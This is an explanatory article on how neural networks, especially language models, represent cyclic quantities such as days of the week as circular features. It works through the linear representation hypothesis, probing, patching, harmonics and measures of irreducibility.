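# Circular and Periodic Features in Neural Networks: How Models Represent Days of the Week and Other Cycles

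## Activations, directions and features: the background

Days of the week, months, hours on a clock and the last digit of a number that counts upward all repeat in a cycle. Neural networks, the trained systems behind today's language models, often represent the values of such a quantity as points around a circle, which researchers call a circular feature. This doesn't fit well with the standard account of how networks hold information, in which each concept has its own straight direction and can only become stronger or weaker along it. If the days were numbered from Monday (0) to Sunday (6) and placed along such a direction, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends, though they are one day apart, and the next step after Sunday would be a day 7, which does not exist.

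### What a network holds while it reads

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model holds a list of numbers called the activation vector. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers and activation vectors of 768 numbers. We can picture its activation vector at the word "Monday" as a point in 768-dimensional space that moves a little at every layer.

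The point moves by addition. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms whatever is present at a single position. Both add their output to the vector they receive:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this running total, called the residual stream, as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to.

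A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as "this token names a weekday" or "this sentence is in French". Barez and colleagues also require that changing the representation changes what the model does. This requirement matters for circles because a ring can appear in a plot without affecting the model's output.

An old idea was that each feature has its own neuron, or entry in the activation vector. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) contrasts this with the view that many neurons together encode each concept, which shifts attention to the whole vector. Single neurons in language models tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers turned to directions, which are fixed vectors in activation space. The dot product measures how far an activation extends along a direction. For example, the dot product of the direction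 (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (3, 1) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Adding twice the direction to the activation gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the dot product by 2, to 4.6.

### How directions became the standard unit

Interest in directions goes back to word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers, one for each word in a vocabulary. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained such vectors and used them to solve analogies by arithmetic. To find the word that is to "small" what "biggest" is to "big", they computed biggest − big + small and looked for the nearest word vector, which in a well-trained set is "smallest". They also repeated an earlier, now well-known finding that King − Man + Woman lands closest to Queen. If the same offset turns "big" into "biggest" and "small" into "smallest", then that offset, which is a direction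 in the vector space, seems to carry a meaning.

The evidence was less consistent than the famous example suggests. On a test of 19,544 analogies, one of the team's models correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar. The search for each answer excluded the three words in the question. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, had a reported accuracy of 75% on analogy tests but scored below 30% on a larger one.

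Part of the problem, according to Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) in *Analogies minus analogy test*, is that offsets from countries to capital cities may all point roughly the same way, even for mismatched pairs such as France and London. The direction then separates countries from cities but does not show which city belongs to which country. Using measures that distinguish this effect from a consistent relationship between correct pairs, they still found real regularities in several popular sets of word vectors.

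A linear probe looks for a direction in a model's activations that predicts a label. A researcher collects activation vectors *h* with known labels and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h* + *b* predicts the label. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 case in which Neel Nanda and co-workers probed a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A black stone belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next, so its reading along the ownership direction reverses from move to move. The network did represent the information along a direction, but the first probes were trained to predict the wrong label. The same problem could arise with weekdays, because a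 number from 0 to 6 may be the wrong target for a probe.

A successful probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, but later layers may never use that property. A flexible enough probe can also succeed by fitting noise. To check for this, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and reporting how much better it does on the real labels.

Steering goes further: the researcher changes the activation during a run and observes the effect on the output. The change adds a multiple of a direction, replacing *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the steering vector and *α* sets the size of the push. A common way to find *v* is to average the activations over prompts that show some behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that do not. For example, subtracting the average over requests that a chat model answers from the average over requests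 that it refuses gives a vector that can push the model towards or away from refusing. Barez and colleagues warn that a vector found on one kind of text may fail on another, and that a push can work through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, drew these results together into a general claim, the linear representation hypothesis. On this view an activation vector is a sum of directions, each multiplied by a strength:

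*h*(*x*) ≈ *α*₁(*x*)*v*₁ + *α*₂(*x*)*v*₂ + … + *α*ₘ(*x*)*v*ₘ

Here *x* is the input, each *v* is the fixed direction of one feature, and each *α* is the strength of that feature for this input. The formula accounts for the analogies. Suppose the vector for "king" is royal + male, "queen" is royal + female, "man" is male and "woman" is female. Then king − man + woman leaves royal + female, the vector for "queen".

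The strength of a feature like anger is easy to interpret because anger comes in degrees. For features that do not, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets strength as roughly how much evidence the input gives for the feature. A stronger "Tuesday" feature would then mean more evidence for Tuesday, rather than a later day of the week.

One practical reason to expect networks to represent features as directions is that neurons can easily detect them. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations below it and then applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Elhage and colleagues point out that a neuron can therefore pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step, whereas a feature in a more complex form would take several layers to extract. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering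 Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tentatively suggests that networks may also use directions because transformers regularly rescale their activation vectors to a standard size, which doesn't change the vectors' direction.

It is less clear how far the hypothesis extends. Its strong form covers every feature a network uses, and its weak form covers only some. A single good counterexample refutes the strong form, and Lee and colleagues list several. These include the circles for weekdays and months that Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in language models (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls a demanding version of the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers. The weak form is hard to refute, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as a feature it doesn't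 cover. The meaning of "linear" is also disputed because, as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) acknowledged, the 2022 definition conflated being one-dimensional with obeying the rules of addition and scaling.

Despite this, use of the idea has grown. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers with the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and a large share of those they reviewed assume it to justify their methods. Claims about circular features also need the remedy they propose, which is to tie each claim to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset, and to state whether the model uses the feature or whether it can only be read from the activations.

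### More features than dimensions

A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model presumably represents more than 768 properties of text. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks do this through superposition, using directions that overlap slightly. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so superposition can allow a network to represent far more properties than it has dimensions.

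*Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated superposition in small networks that had to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

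The drawback is interference. Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is present at strength 1, the dot product is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each neighbour and −0.81 along the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values. Adding a constant offset of −0.31 before the ReLU removes the neighbours' values too and leaves 0.69 for the true feature. But if two features that are not neighbours are both present at strength 1, the dot product is only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the absent feature between them. After the offset and ReLU, only the absent feature has a nonzero output, so the arrangement works well only if such features rarely occur together.

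The five features in this pentagon are unrelated and their order around the centre has no meaning, so the pentagon is not a circular feature like the weekday example. The toy result also does not settle whether superposition occurs in large language models. Barez and colleagues still class that as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can respond to unrelated concepts for other reasons.

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a very large stock, one can try to recover the stock without deciding in advance what to look for. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list of strengths *z*, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as *ĥ* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …, up to a constant offset. The vectors *d* are the atoms, and together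 they form the dictionary. Training adjusts both parts to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalises the total strength, so a larger *λ* makes the autoencoder use fewer atoms. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest strengths, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150.

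Researchers then infer what an atom represents from the texts on which it is active. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, one atom responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its activation drew the model's output towards the bridge. Results are usually less clean than this. According to Barez and colleagues, training again from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of the atoms. An atom for "starts with S" may also be inactive on the word "short" because a more specific atom already represents that information. The training objective favours descriptions with few active atoms, which makes it harder to capture any feature that needs two dimensions at once.

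### Finding a plane and testing it

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older and simpler way to look for structure. It subtracts the average from a set of activation vectors and finds the direction along which they spread out most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting the vectors on the plane defined by the first two directions gives the flat picture that preserves the most spread. Jeffrey Elman used PCA in 1991 to follow the internal state of a small network as it read a sentence word by word.

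To study the days of the week, a researcher might take one activation vector per day. Seven points have at most six independent directions of variation around their average, however large the space, and PCA ranks these directions by how much variance each explains. If the days form a ring and the ring is the largest source of variation among them, it will show up in the first two components. But another difference, such as how common each day's name is in written text, could account for more of the variation. Barez and colleagues report that PCA did worse than most of the simple alternatives in recent benchmarks for detecting and steering concepts, which they attribute to the fact that the directions with the most variance are not necessarily the most relevant ones.

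A plot also doesn't show whether the model uses the structure it displays. Patching tests this by copying some of the activations from one run into another. For example, a researcher runs a model on "Two days after Monday is" and records how strongly it prefers "Wednesday" to "Sunday". The researcher then runs the prompt again, replacing the activation vector at "Monday" in one layer with the vector the model produced at "Friday" in "Two days after Friday is". The change in preference between the two runs measures the inserted vector's effect. If the answer changes to "Sunday", information about the starting day passed through that layer and position. If nothing changes, the conclusion is weaker, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

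The vectors for "Monday" and "Friday" may differ in many ways besides the days' places in the week, so swapping the whole vector does not show which part of it changed the answer. A more precise test keeps most of the "Monday" vector and replaces only the part in a chosen plane, such as one found with PCA or a pair of probes, with the matching part of the "Friday" vector. If the answer still changes to "Sunday", that plane alone contains enough information about the day to change the model's answer.

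## Why seven days fit on a circle and not on a line

Swapping the part of an activation that lies in a plane makes sense as a test only if the model needs a plane to represent the days. A single direction would use one dimension instead of two, and the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis predicts that the model uses a single direction. With only seven days, we can work out by hand what a single direction can do and what a second dimension adds.

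### Seven days on a line

On a line with Monday at 0 and Sunday at 6, six of the seven steps from one day to the next have length 1, but the step from Sunday to Monday has length 6.

A different order helps somewhat. In the sequence Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday, every day is within two slots of the day before it and the day after it. Pressing a ring flat would give this order. But Wednesday is now closer to Saturday and Sunday, which are each three days away in the week, than to Tuesday and Thursday. No order can put all calendar neighbours in adjacent slots, because the week has seven pairs of neighbours, counting Sunday and Monday, and seven points in a row have only six adjacent pairs.

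The problem is worse for a quantity that varies continuously around the cycle, such as the exact time in the week. Any continuous map from the cycle to a line gives the same position to two moments exactly half a week apart. To prove this, let *f*(*t*) be the position on the line at time *t*, measured in days, so that *f*(*t* + 7) = *f*(*t*). Define

*g*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* + 3.5)

Half a week later, this difference is *g*(*t* + 3.5) = *f*(*t* + 3.5) − *f*(*t* + 7) = −*g*(*t*). So *g* is either zero at both times or positive at one and negative at the other. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that changes sign must pass through zero. Wherever *g* is zero, *f*(*t*) = *f*(*t* + 3.5). For example, if *g* is zero at noon on Monday, then that time and midnight at the end of Thursday have the same position on the line.

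A cycle can be laid out on a line only if there is a jump somewhere in it. *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to define a continuous representation. It considers a network that outputs a few numbers, a formula *f* that turns those numbers into a rotation, and a formula *g* that turns a rotation into numbers, such that *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *x* for every rotation *x*. The representation is continuous if *g* has no jumps. An angle between 0 and 360 degrees is not continuous, because turns of 1 degree in opposite directions are nearly the same rotation but have the angles 1 and 359. The cosine and sine of the angle, taken as a pair, are continuous.

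*On Representation of 3D Rotation in the Context of Deep Learning* (2024) describes how the jump affects training. If the right answer is 359 degrees and the network outputs 1, the rotation is off by only 2 degrees but the numerical error is 358, so training pushes the output through every wrong angle in between.

Zhou and colleagues proved that every representation of three-dimensional rotations with four or fewer numbers has a discontinuity, and they measured the errors that result. They trained a small network to convert rotation matrices into a chosen representation, from which a fixed formula recovered the matrix. With continuous representations of five and six numbers, no test error exceeded 2 degrees. With three common representations of three or four numbers, most errors were below 25 degrees, but some reached 180. Accuracy also depended on more than continuity, since the five-number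 version did worse than the six-number one at estimating how far a cloud of points in the shape of an aeroplane had turned.

Xiang and Li (2020), in *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, proved that the topology of certain problems causes such failures, whatever the architecture or training procedure. They also found that extra dimensions do not always help, because the input may have symmetries. For example, a rectangle seen from above looks the same after half a turn, so a continuous network's output must return to its starting value, although the rotation is now on the opposite side of the circle.

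Engineers chose the representation in all these experiments, but nobody specifies how a language model should represent the day. So although the results show that a jump is hard to learn, they don't show that a language model will avoid one.

It is also unclear whether the proof for the continuous case applies to weekdays. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) state in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that if the values of a feature form a circle and the map into activation space is continuous and one-to-one, then the activations form a loop. If the feature has only seven separate values, the result requires only seven distinct points, which could lie on a line.

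The evidence leans towards seven separate values. Engels and colleagues found the days at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them, although phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activations of Mistral 7B, an open language model, partway towards the previous day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured such shifts in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart around the ring (even spacing would be 51.4), but adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. If the model has only seven states, topology does not rule out a line, so the case against a line depends on distances and on how the model gets from one day to the next.

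### The next day as a step

The word analogies suggested that a relationship could be a fixed offset. Suppose there were a "next day" vector *v* of this kind, so that Tuesday = Monday + *v*, Wednesday = Tuesday + *v*, and so on, up to Monday = Sunday + *v*. Following the steps around the whole week gives

Monday = Monday + 7*v*

so 7*v* = 0 and *v* = 0. All seven days would then be the same point. The argument does not mention the number of dimensions, so it is just as valid in a space of 768 dimensions as on a line.

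Trained networks satisfy equations like these only approximately, but a single "next day" vector fails even as an approximation. The vector that best fits the seven actual steps, by least squared error, is their average. The steps around a closed loop add up to zero, so this average is zero however the days are arranged. On the line from 0 to 6, for example, six steps of +1 and one step of −6 average to zero.

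The same problem arises in knowledge graphs, with a cycle of two steps. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as "Ann, married to, Ben". An earlier system, TransE, represented each relation as a vector that should give the second entity's vector when added to the first's. Marriage holds in both directions, so adding its vector twice must lead back to Ann. The vector must therefore be zero, which pushes married people towards the same point. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) replaced the addition with a rotation. It represents each entity as a list of points in the plane (complex numbers), and a relation turns each point by a fixed angle. Marriage can then be a half turn, which moves a point when applied once and returns it to its start when applied twice. RotatE outperformed the best existing methods on the knowledge graphs tested, but the paper also introduced a new way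 of choosing training examples, which may explain part of the improvement.

For a cycle of seven steps, the angle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. Put day *d* at the point

(cos(360°·*d*/7), sin(360°·*d*/7))

with coordinates measured from the centre of the ring. Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.623, 0.782) and Sunday at (0.623, −0.782). Multiplying a day by the following matrix gives the next day:

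```
R = | cos 51.4°   −sin 51.4° |  =  | 0.623   −0.782 |
    | sin 51.4°    cos 51.4° |     | 0.782    0.623 |
```

For Sunday, the first coordinate becomes 0.623 × 0.623 + 0.782 × 0.782 = 1 and the second becomes 0.782 × 0.623 − 0.623 × 0.782 = 0. These are Monday's coordinates, so the wrap-around from Sunday to Monday needs no special treatment.

A rotation is a linear map, since each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, so one weight matrix in a network can carry it out. But it changes each day by a different vector. From Monday to Tuesday the change is (−0.377, 0.782), while from Friday to Saturday it is (0.678, −0.541). A transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so to apply the rotation matrix *R* to the current day *x*, it would have to compute *Rx* − *x* and add that.

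Analogy arithmetic gives wrong answers for this reason. To find the day that is to Friday what Tuesday is to Monday, we compute Tuesday − Monday + Friday and get (−1.278, 0.348). The nearest day to that point is Thursday, but the correct answer is Saturday. The offset from Monday to Tuesday points backward through the week when we add it to Friday, because Friday is on the far side of the circle.

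A linear map in one dimension cannot do the same job as the rotation. It would have the form *x* → *ax* + *b*, and seven applications would have to return every day to its own position. That requires *a*⁷ = 1, and the only real solution is *a* = 1. The map then just adds *b*, and 7*b* = 0, so *b* = 0 and all seven days share one position. A linear "next day" map that keeps the days apart therefore needs at least two dimensions.

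Applying the same matrix repeatedly gives longer steps. Applying it twice, for example, turns a day by 102.9 degrees and gives the day after next. Each rotation matrix adds a fixed number of days. If the number of days is also an input, as in "four days after Monday", the network has to combine two angles, which involves multiplying coordinates.

### What a weighted sum can read from the circle

Probes and neurons both start with a weighted sum of activations, so the positions of the days determine what either can extract in one step. To detect Monday, we can use Monday's direction as the weights. The sum is then 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A neuron that subtracts 0.8 from this sum and applies a ReLU is active only on Monday. The days are evenly spaced around the circle, so the same method works for the other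 six.

The weekend is easier to detect than a single day. Saturday and Sunday both score 0.90 along the direction halfway between them, and the next highest days, Friday and Monday, score 0.22. The gap is 0.68, compared with 0.38 for a single day.

No threshold on a weighted sum can pick out exactly Monday and Thursday. Suppose a sum were above the threshold on those two days and at or below it on the others. A weighted sum changes evenly along any straight segment, so it would be above the threshold everywhere on the segment from Monday to Thursday and at or below it everywhere on the segment from Tuesday to Friday. But the two segments cross, and at the crossing point the sum cannot be both above the threshold and at or below it.

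One threshold on the circle can separate only a run of consecutive days from the rest. There are 42 such runs, so with the empty set and the full week, one threshold can pick out 44 of the 128 possible sets of days. On the line from 0 to 6, one threshold can pick out only 14 sets, and Tuesday on its own is not among them. A network can still detect "Monday or Thursday" from a circle by using one neuron for each day and adding their outputs, but this takes an extra layer.

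The day's number is also hard to read from the circle. If we fit a weighted sum of the two coordinates, plus a constant, to the numbers 0 to 6, the least-squares solution is 3 − cosine − 2.08 × sine, which explains about 66% of the variance.

| Day | Number | Cosine | Sine | Best linear estimate of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
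| Wednesday | 2 | −0.22 | 0.97 | 1.20 |
| Thursday | 3 | −0.90 | 0.43 | 3.00 |
| Friday | 4 | −0.90 | −0.43 | 4.80 |
| Saturday | 5 | −0.22 | −0.97 | 5.25 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.62 | −0.78 | 4.00 |

The estimate puts Monday after Wednesday and Sunday before Friday. A researcher who probed a perfect, noiseless ring for the day number would get a respectable score of 66% and might conclude that the model represents the days on a slightly noisy line. The researcher could spot the mistake by checking the errors, which are largest on either side of the wrap-around. Engels and colleagues avoided the problem with a circular probe, which is exactly right on a perfect ring. They reduced the activations to five principal components to limit overfitting, then trained two linear probes to predict the cosine and sine of the day's angle.

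The sine column gives each day's position along a single direction in the plane of the ring. All seven values differ, so in principle the sine alone identifies the day. But in increasing order the days run Saturday, Sunday, Friday, Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday, and Monday is closer to Thursday (0.43) than to Tuesday (0.78). The closest pairs are only 0.19 apart, while neighbours on the ring are 0.87 apart, so a small amount of noise that would be harmless in the plane could make one day look like another on the line.

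The seven sine values differ only because seven is odd. Two points on the circle have the same sine if they mirror each other across the vertical axis, and each day's mirror image falls halfway between two neighbouring days, so no two days share a value. A 24-hour clock has an even number of hours, and London points out in *Encoding cyclical continuous features* that the sine alone gives midnight and noon the same value. The cosine alone gives some days the same value even in a seven-day week, for example Tuesday and Sunday.

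### A test on bicycle rentals

Statisticians and machine-learning engineers often supply the two coordinates by hand when a model's inputs include the time. The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, compares several ways of encoding the hour, the day of the week and the month for a linear model that predicts hourly demand for rental bicycles, while keeping the weather data and other inputs the same.

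| Encoding of the time | Input columns in total | Average error, as a share of maximum demand |
|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 19 | 14.2% |
| Sine and cosine | 22 | 12.5% |
| A separate column for each hour, day and month | 59 | 9.9% |
| Smooth overlapping bumps around each cycle | 37 | 9.7% |

With the hour encoded as a plain number, the predictions jumped at midnight, when the hour goes from 23 to 0. Sine and cosine removed the jump, but the error fell only a little. A weighted sum of one sine and one cosine with the same period is a single wave, with one peak and one trough per cycle. Demand on a working day has two peaks, when people travel to work and when they travel home. The other two encodings let the model raise or lower its prediction for particular hours.

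These differences matter mainly because the model is linear. A model made of decision trees, which can split the hours wherever it helps, had an error of 4.4% with plain numbers. A large network is also nonlinear, so it could in principle work with a poor encoding, but it would need extra computation to undo it.

The scikit-learn documentation suggests another remedy for the linear model, which is to add sines and cosines that oscillate more than once per cycle.

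### Harmonics

Each such pair is a harmonic. For seven days, harmonic *k* puts day *d* at

(cos(360°·*kd*/7), sin(360°·*kd*/7))

With *k* = 1 this is the plain circle. With *k* = 2, each day is 102.9 degrees on from the previous one, so the week goes round twice. The seven points are still evenly spaced, but their order around the circle is now Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. With *k* = 3 the order is Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Tuesday, Sunday, Friday, Wednesday. Higher values of *k* add nothing new, because *k* = 4 gives the mirror image of *k* = 3. The three harmonics have two coordinates each, which makes six dimensions, the most that seven points can span.

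A code can contain all three harmonics at different strengths *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃. The squared distance between two days that are *m* days apart is then

2*a*₁²(1 − cos(360°·*m*/7)) + 2*a*₂²(1 − cos(360°·2*m*/7)) + 2*a*₃²(1 − cos(360°·3*m*/7))

If only the first harmonic is present, Thursday is 2.2 times as far from Monday as Tuesday is. If all three harmonics have strength 1, the three cosines add up to −½ for every pair of days, so the squared distance is always 7 and the distances no longer reflect the calendar order. Apart from its size and centre, this arrangement is the same as seven perpendicular directions, one for each day, which is how the standard account would represent seven unrelated concepts.

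Every mixture of the harmonics preserves the step to the next day, because the step rotates the first harmonic by 51.4 degrees, the second by 102.9 and the third by 154.3. When each day has its own direction, these rotations together move the activity from each day's direction to the next day's.

| | Line from 0 to 6 | Circle | One direction per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions in which the days vary | 1 | 2 | 6 |
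| Distance from Monday to Sunday, relative to Monday to Tuesday | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance from Monday to Thursday, relative to Monday to Tuesday | 3 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Adding one fixed vector gives the next day | for six days of seven | no | no |
| One linear map gives the next day | no | yes | yes |
| Sets of days that one threshold can pick out, of 128 | 14 | 44 | 128 |
| Variance of the day number that a weighted sum explains | 100% | 66% | 100% |

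A circle keeps neighbouring days close together and uses only two dimensions, but a weighted sum can compute fewer functions of the day from it than from seven separate directions.

Adding the second harmonic to the circle recovers much of what is missing. A weighted sum then explains 87% of the variance in the day number, and one threshold can pick out 114 of the 128 sets, including "Monday or Thursday". To see how, take the product

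(1 − cos(angle from Monday)) × (1 − cos(angle from Thursday))

The expression is zero on Monday and Thursday and at least 0.46 on every other day. Multiplying out the brackets gives a constant, some first-harmonic terms and a product of two cosines, which equals a constant plus a cosine that completes two cycles per week. The expression is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of the first two harmonics. If the second harmonic is weak, the readout needs large weights on its coordinates, which also magnify any noise in those coordinates.

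Modell and colleagues make a similar argument about why curves in activation space bend into more dimensions than seem necessary. If a model represents a number along a simple arc, a weighted sum can recover the number but not, say, its square. With extra directions for the square and the cube, a weighted sum can compute any cubic function of the number. Their working hypothesis is that networks arrange their representations so that weighted sums can compute as much as possible.

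Real rings seem to include more than the first harmonic. In Mistral 7B, Modell and colleagues found that the loops for days and months also ripple up and down along a third principal component, which the usual flat plot doesn't show. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows the same for small autoencoders, most clearly for the months. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives codes of this kind for word vectors, with one strength for each harmonic. Higher harmonics are weaker because of how often the words occur near each other in text, so the lowest harmonic forms the loop and the higher ones form the ripples.

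Suppose the three harmonics have strengths 1, ½ and ⅓. Thursday is then 1.5 times as far from Monday as Tuesday is, a ratio between those for a plain circle and for seven separate directions. A plot of the first two PCA components would show the plain circle, with the days forming a perfect heptagon, but it would capture only 73% of the variance among them. If a researcher replaced Monday's position in that plane with Friday's, the first harmonic would take Friday's value while the other two kept Monday's. A weak effect on the model's answer could then mean that later layers also use the higher harmonics, rather than that they ignore the circle.

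## In what sense a circular feature is linear

Whether a circular feature counts as linear depends on the definition. No single direction can represent the week, but a rotation is a linear map, and one weighted sum with a threshold can detect any day on the circle. Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) first published their paper on weekday circles as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, and later changed "Linear" to "One-Dimensionally Linear". Before the change, Chris Olah of Anthropic replied in the July 2024 *Circuits Updates*. He separated two claims that the 2022 definition had conflated, that features are one-dimensional and that they obey the rules of addition and scaling.

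### When a feature needs two dimensions

Plotting any two unrelated features against each other gives a two-dimensional picture, so Engels and colleagues needed a definition that excludes such pairs. They define an *n*-dimensional feature as a function that assigns a point in *n*-dimensional space to each input on which the feature is active. For the weekday ring, those inputs are the weekday tokens and *n* is 2. The points for many inputs form a cloud.

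A feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift the cloud so that its coordinates split into two groups, *a* and *b*, that meet one of two conditions. The cloud is separable if the groups are statistically independent:

*p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)

The paper's example is the latitude and longitude of places. If knowing how far north a town lies tells us nothing about how far east it lies, the map consists of two one-dimensional features that happen to occur together. (Real towns fit this only roughly, because land is not spread evenly over the globe.)

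The cloud is a mixture if it consists of two parts that never occur together, one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole:

*p*(*a*, *b*) = *w* *p*₁(*a*) *δ*(*b*) + (1 − *w*) *p*₂(*a*, *b*)

Here *w* is the share of inputs in the smaller part, and *δ*(*b*) means that *b* is exactly zero there. A code with one direction for each language is a mixture because French tokens, for example, are active only along the French direction and so lie on their own line. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

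Real activations are noisy and never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced each condition with a score. The separability index is

*S* = min *I*(*a*; *b*)

where *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits that one group of coordinates reveals about the other, and the minimum is over all rotations and all ways of splitting the coordinates. A value near zero means that some rotation makes the groups almost independent. In two dimensions, the team tried 1,000 angles and estimated the mutual information at each by sorting the points into a 40 × 40 grid.

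The mixture index is

*M* = max *P*( |*v*·*f* + *c*| < *ε* √E[(*v*·*f* + *c*)²] )

where *f* is the feature's point for a random input and the maximum is over all vectors *v* and constants *c*. In a plane, the points with *v*·*f* + *c* = 0 form a line. The index is the largest share of the cloud that fits into a narrow strip around any line, with the width of the strip set by *ε* and by how far the points lie from the line on average. A high value suggests that a lower-dimensional feature is hiding in the cloud. On artificial data, Engels and colleagues took 36% as a sign of a mixture and 18% as a sign that there was none. They also took a separability index of at least 0.5 bits as evidence that a feature is not separable.

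### The two tests applied to the week

If all seven days are equally common and there is no noise, identifying a day takes log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. For most orientations of the axes, either coordinate alone identifies the day, so the two coordinates share all 2.81 bits. They share the least when one axis points at a day. If the cosine axis points at Monday, the cosine identifies Monday but leaves the other six days in pairs with equal values. The separability index is this minimum, 1.95 bits, so the circle is far from separable.

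If each of the seven days has its own direction, the split whose two groups share the least information puts position along Monday's direction in one group and everything else in the other. That position has only two values, Monday or not Monday, and has an entropy of 0.59 bits. The remaining coordinates determine it completely, so the index is 0.59. This is lower than the circle's index, but it is above zero because the days exclude one another.

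The mixture index separates the two codes more clearly. On the circle, a line can pass through at most two days, and the strip allowed by *ε* = 0.1 is too narrow to include a third, so the index is 2/7, or 29%. With seven separate directions, position along Monday's direction is zero on the other six days, so the index is 6/7, or 86%. By these tests, seven separate directions are a mixture, and the circle is much closer to irreducible.

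Under the strict definition, however, the seven-day circle is also a mixture. Monday is a single point, which has fewer dimensions than the plane and never occurs together with the other days. Any finite set of points is a mixture for the same reason. A ring with points all the way round is not, and its mixture index at *ε* = 0.1 is 22%. Engels and colleagues accept that their definition does not require continuity, but say that continuity would lower the index. So the case for treating the weekday ring as irreducible is a matter of degree, and depends partly on whether the positions between the days mean anything.

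Higher harmonics cause another difficulty. If a ring contains all three harmonics, its seven points span six dimensions, and any six of them lie in a flat five-dimensional slice. The mixture index is then 86% again, no matter how faint the higher harmonics are, as long as noise does not hide them. To make the calculation manageable, Engels and colleagues scored the features they found in GPT-2 one plane at a time, using neighbouring pairs of principal components, and averaged the results. But a good score for the planes does not show that the whole feature is irreducible.

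The indices also describe only how the points are distributed, and the model may use the points differently. An appendix to the paper gives an alternative definition based on patching. If patching a subspace from one prompt into another produces the first prompt's answer for every pair of prompts in a task, the subspace holds everything the task needs. The representation is multi-dimensional if no one-dimensional subspace meets this condition. This definition is closer to what we want to know about a ring, which is how the model uses it. The team did not make it the main definition because it requires a chosen set of prompts, and they wanted to find features without deciding in advance where to look.

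### Superposition with planes

With irreducible features as the units, Engels and colleagues rewrote the superposition hypothesis. In the original version, an activation is a sum of directions multiplied by strengths. In theirs it is

*h*(*x*) ≈ *V*₁*f*₁(*x*) + *V*₂*f*₂(*x*) + … + *V*ₘ*f*ₘ(*x*)

where each *f* is the list of a feature's coordinates and each *V* is a matrix that places those coordinates in activation space. For a one-dimensional feature, *V* is a single direction and *f* a single strength, as before. For the weekday ring, *V* has two columns and *f* is the cosine and sine of the day's angle. The token "Monday" in an English news report might then be the sum of a point on the ring, a multiple of an "English" direction and a multiple of a "news" direction.

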